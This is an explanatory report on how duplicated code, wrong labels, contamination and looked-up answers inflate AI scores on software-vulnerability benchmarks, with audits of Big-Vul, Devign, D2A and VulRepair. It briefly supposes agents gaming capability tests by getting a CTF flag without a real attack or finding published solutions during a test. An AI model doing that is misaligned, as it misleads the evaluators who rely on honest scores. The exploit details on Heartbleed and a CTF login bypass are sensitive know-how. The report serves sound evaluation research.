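# How dataset artifacts inflate the measured security capabilities of AI systems

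## How security benchmarks are built and what their scores mean

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner never intended, such as give away a password or run the attacker's code. AI systems can now find vulnerabilities, repair them, and write exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of code or tasks with known answers, so that they can compare different systems' scores. AI companies and governments consider some of these scores when they judge how much harm a model could do, or how much it could help defenders.

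A score can also go up for reasons that have little to do with security skill. If a detector's training data and its test contain the same function, the detector can get that function right from memory. If the test's labels contain mistakes, a detector that has learned those mistakes is marked correct for repeating them. Both are *dataset artifacts*, properties of a dataset that come from how people built it and change a model's score without reflecting the ability under test. Audits have found serious artifacts in several of the most widely used vulnerability datasets.

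### From a disclosed flaw to a labelled function

Most of these datasets come from public records of repaired bugs. One example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL supports a "heartbeat" message that lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the actual length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

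Heartbleed is listed as CVE-2014-0160 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of disclosed flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to each CVE entry, including a type from a standard list called CWE. Heartbleed's type is CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. Entries and bug trackers often link to the repair too. OpenSSL's developers, like most, keep their code in a system that records each change as a *commit*, and the commit that repairs a vulnerability is its *fixing commit*. Heartbleed's fixing commit added the missing length checks to two functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), `tls1_process_heartbeat` and `dtls1_process_heartbeat`. The two functions do the same work for two related protocols, and their code is nearly identical.

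Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) used the standard method for turning such records into data in *DIVERSEVUL*. They crawled two websites that track security issues, collected the links to commits, downloaded the projects, and extracted every function that a fixing commit had changed, along with the unchanged functions in the same files. They labeled each changed function "vulnerable" in its version before the commit and "safe" in its version after it, and labeled all unchanged functions safe. This produced 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones from 7,514 commits in 797 projects. The same method applied to Heartbleed would produce two vulnerable functions, their two repaired versions, and many other safe functions from the same files.

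This method is attractive because it requires almost no manual code review. For Devign, an earlier dataset, three security researchers reviewed the commits by hand, which took around 600 hours. Even they labelled whole commits rather than individual functions, and each changed function received its commit's label. Other dataset builders have used warnings from automatic code checkers as labels, or used artificial examples, which Chen and colleagues describe as accurately labelled but simpler than real software.

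Errors can enter this recipe at three points, starting with the choice of commit. Developers who discuss a flaw often link to both the change that caused it and the change that fixed it. Heartbleed, for example, entered OpenSSL with the heartbeat feature, in a commit at the end of 2011. A crawler that mistook that commit for the fix would label the older, harmless versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable, and the new code containing Heartbleed as safe. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues drop links from comments that contain "introduced" or "first included", and check by hand every commit that changed at least ten functions. They would still miss a commit that introduced a flaw if it changed fewer than ten functions and the comment linking to it was worded differently.

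The next step is to mark each function as vulnerable or safe. For Heartbleed, the rule "changed means vulnerable" works because both changed functions had the flaw. But developers also tidy nearby code or adjust a caller in the same commit, and the rule marks those functions as vulnerable too. Some flaws lie in how several functions work together, so no single function is clearly the vulnerable one. The rule also marks an unchanged function as safe even if it has a flaw that nobody has found yet. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 87 highly cited papers on vulnerability detection, notes that when developers repair the same function twice, the version in between gets the label "safe" from the first repair and "vulnerable" from the second. *Label noise* is the general term for examples marked vulnerable or safe when the opposite is true.

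Finally, researchers split the dataset, training the detector on one part and testing it on the rest. Many have split at random, which could easily put `tls1_process_heartbeat` in the training data and `dtls1_process_heartbeat` in the test data. These are *near-duplicates*, samples that match except for formatting, names or a few statements. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing a short fingerprint of each function's exact text, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so a pair like this would remain. A random split also puts code from the same project on both sides. The detector may then learn a *spurious feature*, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the vulnerability, such as a project's naming and layout habits. In practice, people want to run a detector on projects outside its training data, so Chen and colleagues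 also tested on whole projects they had held out of training.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as vulnerable | Cleared as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually vulnerable | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Actually safe | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Precision** is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable: 30/100, or 30%.
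- **Recall** is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags: 30/50, or 60%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40 here. It is high only when both are high.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe functions that the detector flags: 70/950, or 7.4%.
- **Flag rate** is the share of all functions that it flags, right or wrong: 100/1,000, or 10%.
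- **Matthews correlation** (MCC) uses all four cells. Multiply the two correct counts, subtract the product of the two wrong counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals: (30 × 880 − 70 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950), or about 0.38. A perfect detector gets 1, and one whose flags have no relation to the truth gets about 0.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 910/1,000, or 91%. A program that never flags anything would score 95% while finding no vulnerabilities. The rarer vulnerable functions are, the more accurate such a program appears. Ristea and colleagues report that vulnerable functions make up 5.4% of DiverseVul and 0.3% of a later dataset, Real-Vul, where the same program would be 99.7% accurate.

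F1 avoids that problem, which is partly why 68 of the 87 papers in the survey report it. But it depends heavily on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test set. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, were tested on 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, it would flag 300 of the vulnerable functions and about 37 of the safe ones. Its precision would rise to 89% and its F1 to 0.72, although the detector would be no better than before. In Devign, the most popular dataset in the survey, 45% of the functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would get an F1 of 0.62. Its flag rate of 100% would show that it can't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Its MCC would show this too, since MCC is by convention 0 when a program gives the same answer every time, but few papers in the survey report MCC.

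Whether anyone would use the tool depends on its false positive rate. Chen and colleagues point out that a project can have tens of thousands of functions. The example detector would raise 1,400 false alarms on a project with 20,000 functions and the same mix as in the table.

Another measure, *pair-correct*, uses pairs made up of the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function. It is the share of pairs in which the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. The versions of `tls1_process_heartbeat` before and after the fix differ by a few lines, so a detector that relies on general style will give both the same answer and get no credit. Flipping a coin for each version would score 25% on average.

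### Four kinds of test

Most of the older research uses function classification, the test described so far. In 86% of the papers that Ristea and colleagues surveyed, the detector gives only a yes or no, and in the most common setup by far, it sees a single function and judges that function. This test takes little compute to run on thousands of examples, but it leaves out the rest of the program and doesn't require the detector to prove that the flaw is real.

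A *CTF* ("capture the flag") *task* is a security puzzle whose solution reveals a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four competitions for human professionals. One task, called MOTP, gives an AI agent (a model that can run commands and see what they return) the address of a small web server and a copy of the server's code. One file in the copy reveals the username and password. Another checks the one-time login code with PHP's loose `==` comparison, which treats the value `true` as equal to almost any text. An agent that notices both can log in without knowing the code and read the real flag, which is only on the server because the copy contains a dummy. The agent scores 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 otherwise, though a variant of the test breaks the task into smaller questions and gives partial credit. The fastest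 human team's time on each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, gives a rough measure of difficulty. The grader checks only the submitted string, which makes grading easy but means that an agent can also score 1 if it gets the flag without a successful attack.

Reproduction tests use real software with *known vulnerabilities*, flaws that have already been disclosed, unlike *zero-days*, which the software's maintainers don't know about. The agent has to write a *proof-of-concept input*, which proves the flaw is real by triggering it. For Heartbleed, that would be a heartbeat message with a false length. CyberGym is the best-known benchmark of this type. Some newer tests supply the triggering input and require the agent to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such test, ExploitGym,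 which uses 869 real vulnerabilities in open-source programs, the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The attack must run unauthorised code and read a secret flag. Agents sometimes exploit a different flaw from the intended one, so an AI judge checks each success. In the runs that Anthropic reports, the judge was the same model that was taking the test, which is not ideal.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines in which an agent has to get from a starting point to a goal deep inside. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Unlike a single puzzle, a range can test whether a model can chain different skills over a long operation. Designers usually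 plant a way in, but the institute's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose design went through a security review, where the model has to discover its own attack path.

### Leakage, contamination and looked-up solutions

People often use one word for three different ways in which an answer can reach the system under test.

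*Leakage* is overlap between a detector's training and test examples. For example, a detector trained on `tls1_process_heartbeat` needs almost no understanding of the code to flag the other, nearly identical function in the OpenSSL pair.

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a language model's pretraining data, which is usually a large part of the public internet. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce this risk, and nearly half of their tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for seven of their eight models. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on later data. Their paper includes the MOTP flag and the name of the file with the bug. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so the paper could well be in the training data of a model of that generation.

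A *looked-up solution* is a published answer that an agent finds during the test, online or in its files. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of their agent with web search. Such an agent could search for the task's name and find a competitor's write-up, even if nothing about the task was in its training data.

The remedies differ too. Neither removing near-duplicates from a detector's training set nor cutting off internet access stops a language model from outputting a flag it memorised in pretraining. A new task is safe from contamination, but an agent with a browser can still find the solution if the organisers post it the next day.

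### How developers and governments use the tests

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something harmful enough to call for safeguards or limits on its release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, using Cybench, so that it could design suitable safeguards before release. Testers usually switch off the model's normal protections for such tests to measure what the underlying model can do.

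Developers compare the results with thresholds they wrote in advance. Anthropic has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations on its own and develop new means of attack. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was approaching Tier 2. Even so, it added blocks on offensive use. It released the model to everyone as Fable, with the blocks, and to vetted users as Mythos, with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

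Benchmark scores are only part of the evidence about a model's security capabilities. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its own framework, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In expert-led testing, the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them.

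Governments also run their own tests. The UK set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Developers cite its work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported the institute's range tests alongside five other evaluations. Test results can also lead to public advice. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after OpenAI's model solved the Zero Energy range.

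## Duplicates and wrong labels in four vulnerability datasets

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi audited four datasets that researchers use for function classification. They checked labels by hand, counted duplicates, and measured how much each problem changed the score of LineVul, one of the best detectors available in 2022. LineVul is small by today's standards, so its exact scores are mostly of historical interest, but researchers kept using the datasets. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024. Big-Vul and Devign each appeared in 36 of them.

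### Where the labels came from

Croft and colleagues chose one dataset for each common source of labels. Big-Vul's builders took theirs from CVE records. They followed links from a CVE database to the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities, then applied the usual rule of labeling changed functions as vulnerable and unchanged functions as safe.

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) introduced the Devign dataset together with a detector of the same name. They built the dataset from developers' commit histories by searching commit messages for security keywords and then sorting the results by hand, which took 600 hours. The part they released covers two projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU.

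*D2A* (Zheng, Pujar and colleagues, 2021) labels code using Infer, a static analyser, which looks for bugs by reading code without running it. Such tools raise too many false alarms. When eight developers reviewed 166 security-related warnings that Infer had raised about OpenSSL, they could confirm only 13. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran Infer on thousands of program versions from just before and just after a likely bug fix. They labelled a warning a probable real bug if it disappeared after the fix, and a probable false alarm if it never disappeared. This gave 18,653 positive and 1,276,970 negative examples from six projects. They checked 57 examples by hand and put the accuracy of the labels at 53%.

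Juliet is a synthetic dataset. A program generates its test cases from templates of known flaws, and each case has a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Its makers built it to test bug-finding tools, and researchers later trained detectors on it.

### What the audit did and found

To check the labels, Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions at random from those labelled vulnerable in each dataset. Two of the researchers independently read the commit, the function, and the CVE entry or analyser warning where there was one, then discussed their disagreements. They asked whether the changed code was related to the reported flaw, not whether an attacker could exploit it. If they couldn't settle a case, they counted the label as correct. They didn't check functions labelled safe, because no procedure can reliably show that a function has no flaw.

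To find duplicates, Croft and colleagues reused a tool from *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018). The tool collects the names and literal values in each piece of code, then divides the number of items two pieces share by the number that appear in either. Two pieces are duplicates if this ratio is above 0.8 when each distinct item counts once and above 0.7 when repeats count too. Croft and colleagues only counted duplicates with the same label, because otherwise nearly every vulnerable function would have been a duplicate of its own repaired version.

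They then trained LineVul on each dataset five times, with a random 80% of the functions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They scored it both on all the test functions and on only those without a duplicate in the training data.

| Dataset | Functions | Labelled vulnerable | Vulnerable labels judged correct | Functions with a duplicate | MCC with duplicates | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
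| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 5.8% | 54% | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.6% | 80% | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 1.4% | 29% | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 36.8% | 100% | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

Removing the duplicates cut LineVul's Matthews correlation by 82% on D2A, 14% on Devign and 10% on Juliet, and made no difference on Big-Vul. The drops came mostly from lower recall, which fell from 0.630 to 0.049 on D2A and from 0.945 to 0.799 on Juliet.

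The D2A score of 0.774 comes from a partly cleaned dataset. Croft and colleagues had already removed functions with contradictory labels, because LineVul learned nothing from D2A without that step. The recall of 0.049 is probably based on a few dozen functions per test set, because only about 2% of D2A's functions have no duplicate and few of those are vulnerable. The exact recall is therefore uncertain, but the fall is far too large for the small sample to explain.

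### Why the effect of duplicates varies so much

A score on a test set with duplicates is a weighted average, as Allamanis showed for performance measures in general. For recall it looks like this:

measured recall = *s* × (recall on duplicates) + (1 − *s*) × (recall on new code)

Suppose that 60% of the vulnerable test functions have a near-duplicate in the training data. The detector catches 95% of these, because it trained on almost the same code with the label attached, and 5% of the rest. Its measured recall is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Someone reading that score would think the detector finds most vulnerabilities, but it would find only 5% of those in code it hasn't seen.

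The inflation depends on both the number of duplicates and how much better the detector does on duplicates than on new code. D2A had very many duplicates and a huge gap, much as in the invented example. Juliet has nearly as many duplicates, but its "new" functions come from the same templates as the old ones, so LineVul still found 80% of them. Devign has few duplicates, and LineVul scored poorly on it to begin with, so the 14% fall there is only 0.04 on the Matthews scale, less than half the absolute size of Juliet's 10% fall.

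LineVul's recall on Big-Vul was almost the same with duplicates (0.765) as without (0.762). When the two recalls in the formula are equal, duplicates have no effect on the result, so near-duplicates can't explain the high score. But Big-Vul's labels give good reason to doubt that the score reflects skill at finding vulnerabilities.

Allamanis found similar variation in models for other code tasks. In two datasets, about 20% of the files were duplicates. Removing duplicates from the test cut the F1 of a function-naming model by 12% and the accuracy of a variable-naming model by 37%. In a separate experiment with one type of model, larger versions gained more from duplicates than smaller ones, presumably because they had more capacity to memorise. A test with many duplicates can therefore rank models incorrectly as well as inflate all their scores.

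Real software contains a lot of repeated code. Croft and colleagues read 30 groups of duplicates from each dataset to find out where the copies came from. Often a dataset contained several versions of the same function from different points in a project's history. Other groups contained small functions that do nearly the same job, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. OpenSSL's two heartbeat functions are a pair of this kind. Developers also copy functions into other files and rename them.

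Each example in D2A is a warning with a trace of how the bug could happen. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate warnings, but a function can have warnings on many lines. Turning D2A into a function dataset, as Croft and colleagues did, therefore repeats the function for every flagged line. The average function had 57 duplicates, and over 94% of the dataset consisted of copies that differed at most in layout and comments. Two of D2A's six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, are also forks of the same code.

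Duplicates are common in other datasets too. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) describes a clean-up of seven vulnerability datasets with 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. The researchers removed repeated pairs, pairs whose two functions were identical, and pairs whose vulnerable function matched the fixed function of another pair. This left 100,745 pairs.

### How safe functions came to be labelled vulnerable

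Croft and colleagues sorted the wrong labels by cause. In Big-Vul, 32 of the 70 labels were wrong. For 15 of these, the commit wasn't the fix for the reported vulnerability. Many were from Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, which supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. Chromium's main repository isn't on GitHub, and the links from CVE entries to its commits were often wrong.

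Another 9 were cleanup changes, which accompany the fix but aren't where the flaw is. One Chromium commit fixed a flaw that occurred when a read-only setting was true. To avoid confusion, the developers also replaced the harmless value "false" with a null pointer in other functions, and those functions were labeled vulnerable too.

The remaining 8 were unrelated changes, such as restyled code or a literal value replaced by a named constant. Software researchers call a commit that mixes a fix with unrelated changes a tangled commit.

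Of Devign's 14 wrong labels, 6 came from unrelated changes, 5 from misidentified fixes and 3 from cleanup. All 50 wrong labels in D2A came from misidentified fixes. The software that picked D2A's commits looked for security-related language in their messages, but a message containing the word "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe memory use. Over 97% of the Infer warnings in D2A were also in the class that Infer rates least reliable.

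*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked labels by having an AI agent rebuild each program as it was before and after the fix and try to trigger the flaw in the labelled function. In one case, a commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable. In three of them, the developers had only added debugging messages. The agent found an input that made the fourth, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. After the fix, the same input produced an ordinary error message. The other three functions showed no fault of their own in either version, so their labels were wrong.

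### How wrong labels raise and lower scores

Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. Precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. Much of each drop comes from the choice of test functions, which had all originally been labelled vulnerable, so precision with the original labels was bound to be 100%. A program that flagged every function would have lost 20%, 46% and 71%, because that share of the labels was wrong. LineVul was therefore no better than such a program at separating the truly vulnerable functions from the mislabelled ones.

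Zhang and Chen ran a fuller version of this test on Big-Vul, with safe functions included. Without retraining, LineVul's precision fell from 0.907 on the original labels to 0.467 on the corrected ones. Part of the drop occurs because the corrected test set has fewer vulnerable functions, which alone lowers precision to 0.757. The rest comes from flagged functions whose "vulnerable" label the audit had overturned. LineVul flagged about eight of these for every ten confirmed vulnerable functions it flagged.

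If 54% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels are correct, as Croft and colleagues estimate, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only 0.54 on the original labels, because the other 46% would count as misses. LineVul's measured recall was higher, at 0.765. On these figures, it must have flagged nearly half of the functions wrongly labelled vulnerable, at minimum, while flagging only about 0.4% of the functions labelled safe.

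LineVul must therefore have learned some spurious feature of the functions given the label, whether or not they had a flaw. That would also explain why its score held up after duplicates were removed. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested another detector trained on Big-Vul. Its F1 fell from 68% on Big-Vul to 3% on a dataset they had rebuilt with stricter labels.

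Wrong labels raise a detector's score only if it can learn them. Mistakes that follow no pattern in the code lower the score, and Croft and colleagues report examples of this too. In D2A, 47% of the functions had an exact copy with the opposite label, because Infer gives the same warning about the same code in one version after another and only one commit changes the flagged lines. A detector has to give identical code the same answer, so it gets one of the two copies wrong. LineVul predicted the more common label, "safe", and identified no vulnerable functions. Removing the contradictory entries raised its Matthews correlation from 0 to 0.748. On Juliet, where a quarter of the entries were contradictory, the same step raised it from 0.910 to 0.999.

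According to *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), Nie and colleagues found in an experiment that 30% label noise can reduce a detector's F1 by more than 20%.

Undiscovered flaws in functions labeled "safe" also lower a good detector's score, because the test counts a false alarm whenever the detector flags one. Most of the few contradictions in Big-Vul come from flaws of this kind that somebody found later, and nobody knows how many are still undiscovered.

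### Is Devign 80% correct or 24% correct?

Croft and colleagues judged 80% of Devign's vulnerable labels correct. A year later Ding and colleagues checked the same dataset, under its other name CodeXGLUE, and got 24%. Several groups have now audited these datasets, and their results differ widely:

| Audit | What they checked | Devign | Big-Vul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 functions per dataset | 80% | 54% | – |
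| Chen and colleagues | 50 functions from DiverseVul, 32 from Big-Vul | – | 25% | 60% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 functions | 24% | – | – |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 functions per dataset | 47% | 39% | 65% |
| Zhang and Chen | All functions labelled vulnerable, by running them | – | 40% confirmed, 43% overturned | 56% confirmed, 11% overturned |

Some of the gap is due to chance in which functions each group sampled. With samples this small, the 95% range is roughly 69–88% for Croft and colleagues' Devign figure and 14–37% for Ding and colleagues'. These ranges are far apart, so most of the gap must come from how the two groups judged the labels.

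Ding and colleagues use a different rule from Croft and colleagues, accepting a "vulnerable" label only if the function is a security risk on its own. One of their examples is a denial-of-service flaw in QEMU caused by repeatedly calling a message-receiving function. The labelled function only shifts some values, so they call it safe. They also reject the label for functions that only call a vulnerable function, whereas Croft and colleagues accept it.

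Rules like these explain nearly all of the difference between two estimates of Big-Vul's label accuracy. Chen and colleagues, who used the same strict rules, found 25% of the labels correct. In another 16% of cases the flaw was spread over several functions, and in 9% the function had changed only to stay consistent with the fix. Counting these cases as correct raises the figure to 50%, close to the 54% that Croft and colleagues found.

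The same adjustment doesn't work for Devign. In 18% of Ding and colleagues' sample, the flaw was spread over several functions, and none of the functions had changed merely for consistency. Adding that 18% to the 24% gives 42%, still only about half of 80%. Ding and colleagues judged the other 58% irrelevant to security, mostly because the commit didn't fix a security flaw. Some commits only moved code or improved compatibility with an operating system. Others had messages like "instrument memory management", which could look security-related to someone skimming for keywords.

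The two groups mainly disagree about which commits are security fixes. Croft and colleagues rejected 5 of their 70 Devign functions (7%) because they judged that the commit wasn't a security fix, while Risse and colleagues rejected 27 of their 100 for the same reason. Devign has no CVE numbers to settle the question, and Croft and colleagues accepted the label when in doubt. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their stricter criteria, but their own breakdown suggests that how reviewers read the commits matters more than the formal rules. Risse and colleagues suggest instead that the 80% included functions labelled safe, but Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

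Careful readers can disagree about whether a function is vulnerable. Croft and colleagues checked 70 Big-Vul functions, all of which were among the 100 that Risse and colleagues checked. Zhang and Chen compared the verdicts. The two groups agreed on 77% of the functions, when about 49% agreement would be expected by chance. The agent that ran the code agreed with Risse and colleagues equally often, on 71 of 92 functions. In most of the other 21, the agent triggered a real defect in a function that Risse and colleagues considered safe because the reported vulnerability was elsewhere or the commit wasn't a security fix.

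The 24% is more relevant to a test in which a detector sees one function and says whether it is vulnerable, because it counts only functions that such a detector should flag. It comes from just 50 functions and a strict definition of a security fix, so the true share could well be higher, and the 47% from Risse and colleagues is a reasonable second estimate. The 80% supports the weaker claim that most of the labelled functions have some connection to a change that plausibly fixed a flaw. That might be enough for someone collecting commits to study, but it doesn't mean that 80% of a detector's correct answers on Devign identify real vulnerabilities.

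## VulRepair: a repair model's accuracy falls from 44% to 9%

Models can also learn to write repairs from pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. *VulRepair* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) presented a model of the same name that reproduced the developers' own patch for 44% of the vulnerable functions in its test, compared with 23% for an earlier model called VRepair. Other researchers then trained and compared their own models on the same dataset. Three groups later found that around half of the test functions were also in the training data. Without the overlap, VulRepair scores about 10%, so it is much less useful to defenders than it appeared.

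### What VulRepair does and how its patches are scored

VulRepair starts from CodeT5, a small language model pretrained on 8.35 million functions in eight programming languages. Fu and colleagues trained it further on vulnerability fixes from the Big-Vul and CVEfixes collections. They split the combined 8,482 pairs into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

The model receives a vulnerable function with its CWE type at the front and markers around the lines that need to change, so it only has to write the replacement code, not find the flaw. For Heartbleed, the input would be `tls1_process_heartbeat` with the type CWE-125 and a marker where the length check should go, and the correct output would be the check. VulRepair takes only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of its input, and about 45% of the functions are longer. In one function from the image editor ImageMagick,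 more than 800 tokens come before the flaw, so the flaw is left out of the model's input.

VulRepair writes 50 candidate patches for each function and gets credit if any of them matches the developers' patch token for token. Exact matching is too strict, because a Heartbleed patch that compared the same two lengths in the opposite order would fix the bug but score zero. Allowing 50 candidates is generous, since a user would have to pick out the right one. With a single candidate, the published score was 30%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching shouldn't be the only measure, but their dataset had no test cases to run.

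Duplicates between the training and test sets especially help a repair model when its output is scored by exact match. A detector trained on a copy of a test function has seen only a yes-or-no label, which it might have guessed anyway, whereas a repair model trained on a copy has seen the entire patch it must reproduce.

Fu and colleagues report that 627 of the test patches (37%) contain a token that isn't in the vulnerable function, and that VulRepair got 234 of these right. Some of the new tokens are probably ordinary words like `NULL`, but others could be names or numbers that nobody could work out from the vulnerable code. Yadav and Wilson (2025) write in *R+R* that they noticed the problem when they read repairs made by models trained on this dataset and saw that some repairs depended on information found only in the repaired code.

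### How much of the test was in the training data

Big-Vul and CVEfixes both draw on CVE records, so they often contain the same fix. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair*, found that about 60% of the pairs were duplicates. CVEfixes also contains duplicates of its own, and its 54% rate of repeated pairs was the highest among the seven datasets cleaned in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. Fu and colleagues merged the two collections and split the result at random, so copies of the same fix ended up in both the training and test data. The dataset nevertheless had a badge that the ACM, a computing society, reserves for research materials that have passed an independent audit.

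Yadav and Wilson counted duplicates in the public version of the dataset, which has 6,776 training examples (including those used for tuning) and 1,706 test examples. 1,593 training examples and 91 test examples repeated another example in the same set. Of the 1,615 distinct test examples, 796 (49%) were also in the training data.

In that count, two examples are the same only if their CWE types also match. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the type, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595 test examples, or 58%. The same function and patch can appear under two types partly because the US National Vulnerability Database revised some entries between the creation of the two collections. A model that has memorised the patch can still use it when the type at the front is different.

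They then retrained VulRepair and three other models, using six random seeds for each and averaging the results. On the original data, VulRepair scored 40.4%, a little below the published 44%, and individual runs ranged from 35% to 43%. They removed the overlap in two separate experiments, deleting the shared examples from the training set in one and from the test set in the other. They repeated both with the broader definition of a duplicate, which ignores the CWE type.

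| Model | Original data | Removed from training | Removed from test | Removed from training, ignoring type | Removed from test, ignoring type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 8.9% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

UniXcoder had the highest score on the original data and the lowest after the copies were removed from the training data. Anyone choosing a model by the original scores could have picked the one that was worst at repairing new code.

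The other two groups got similar results for VulRepair. Zhou, Kim and colleagues reproduced the published score to within 0.2 points, then retrained the model without the overlap, and its accuracy fell from 44.2% to 10.2%. In *How the Training Procedure Impacts the Performance of Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Patching* (2024), Mastropaolo, Nardone and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 42% to 6.9% with ten candidate repairs per function, and from 30% to 3.3% with one.

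### Why the two removals give different scores

Deleting the shared examples from the training set leaves all 1,615 distinct test functions in place. The resulting accuracy of 8.9% is an estimate of how well VulRepair repairs a typical function from these collections when it hasn't seen the answer. The estimate is probably a little low, because the deletion removes 15% of the distinct training examples, and a developer building a real tool would use them all.

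Deleting the shared examples from the test set keeps all 5,183 distinct training examples but leaves only 819 test functions. The resulting 13.2% estimates how well a model trained on all the available data repairs functions that have no copy in that data. Yadav and Wilson attribute the higher score to the additional training data, but the test set also changed. When a function was recorded in both collections and one copy was in the test set, the other was usually in the training data, so this method removed most such functions from the test. The remaining 819 are therefore disproportionately functions recorded in only one collection, and they may be easier or harder to repair than the rest. Scoring the first model on the same 819 functions would show how much of the gap is due to the training data.

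The 13.2% score also still includes some leakage. VulRepair repaired about 108 of the 819 functions. The stricter experiment also removed copies with a different CWE type, and VulRepair repaired about 69 of the remaining 672 functions. The 147 removed functions therefore account for roughly 39 successes, a rate of 27%, compared with 10% for the others. So the two stricter scores, 7.1% and 10.3%, are better estimates of VulRepair's ability to reproduce a patch it hasn't seen.

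These figures also roughly indicate how much the model had memorised. If 58% of the test functions had a copy in the training data and VulRepair got 10% of the others right, it must have got about 62% of the copied ones right to average 40%.

### Wrong weakness types and incomplete samples

Many of the examples left after removing duplicates also appear to be flawed. Yadav and Wilson read 68 functions from the reduced test set, covering eight of the ten weakness types that Fu and colleagues had singled out as most dangerous. The CWE type was right for 30 of them (44%), and 38 samples (56%) contained all the code needed to see the flaw and check the repair. Only 21 (31%) met both conditions. Some of the wrong types came from tangled commits, and other samples were missing part of the reference patch.

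The sample of 68 functions is small and leaves out two of the most common vulnerability types, out-of-bounds reads and improper input validation. Yadav and Wilson didn't measure how these errors affect the score. Scoring against a cut-off reference patch would probably penalise a model that writes the full repair, since its output can't match, and credit a model that had memorised the cut-off patch.

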